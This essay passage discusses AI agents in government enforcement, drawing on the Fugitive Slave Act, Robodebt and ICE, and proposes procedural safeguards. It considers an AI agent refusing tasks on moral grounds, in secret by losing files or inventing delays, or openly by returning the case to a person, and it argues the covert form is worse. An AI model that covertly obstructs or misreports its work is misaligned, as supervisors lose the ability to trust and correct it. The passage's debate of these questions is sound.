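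An AI agent could also make the same mistake everywhere. If a human official wrongly refuses a woman's request for protection from a violent husband, she may find a more sympathetic official in another office, but she can't do that if one model handles every request. Outside control of the model could cause the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a single judge might change how every law-following agent interprets a statute. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

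These objections are strongest against an agent that could block a case permanently or that resisted secretly. Human commissioners sometimes pretended to be busy, and their excuses helped people escape. An AI agent that lost files or invented delays would be much more dangerous, because its supervisors could not tell whether it was refusing or malfunctioning and would have good reason to stop trusting it with anything. The objections are much weaker against an agent that openly declines a task, gives its reason and returns the case to a person. The government could still go ahead, but a person would have to do the work or order it done.

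### Safeguards in the procedure

Much of the Act's harm came from its procedure, so better procedure might protect people more reliably than an AI's moral judgment. Four safeguards follow from what the Act left out.

The person affected should be able to answer the claim before an agency acts on it, and the answer must be able to change the result. An AI agent could take a statement from every person and ignore them all, so the agency would have to check how often new information changes the AI's decisions.

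The reward should be the same for either result. A salary or an equal fee would have achieved this for a commissioner. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a fee is whatever its developers reward in training and its supervisors measure afterwards. An agency would recreate the unequal fee of section 8 if it counted only removals, or if it adjusted the software whenever officers disagreed with it, as ICE did.

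People should also be able to appeal to someone who can reverse the decision and correct the same mistake in other cases. Under Robodebt, individual appeals reversed decisions without correcting the same mistake in other cases.

Finally, a named person should be responsible for each serious decision. This would close the gap in the prison example if the law also made that person's agency liable for what the AI did. A signature alone is not enough, because ICE officers almost never overruled a recommendation to detain. The responsible official needs time to read the case, and rejecting the AI's recommendation must be no harder than accepting it.

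Keeping people in these jobs would preserve more of the human check. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a ban on government use of AI agents, though they do not reject it in every case. They argue that agents could improve public services, that governments may need them to supervise private AI systems, and that foreign rivals will use them anyway. These reasons are not very strong for a job like the commissioner's. About forty people handled every fugitive case in ten years, and a government that wants to take away someone's freedom can afford to pay a person to decide the case.

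Fair procedure also cannot protect people to whom an unjust law applies. Letting prisoners testify, paying commissioners the same fee for either decision and allowing appeals would have saved many free people wrongly claimed as slaves. But someone who really had escaped from the claimant would still have been sent back, because the law required it. Only repeal, a court ruling against the Act, rescue, purchase or an official's refusal could have kept him free.

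A legislature determined to enforce such a law is also unlikely to include these safeguards. In 1850, the majority in Congress feared that a fairer hearing would release too many people. An AI agent's ability to refuse is most valuable in this situation, but a government that writes the procedure to suit itself will probably also choose an agent that does not refuse.
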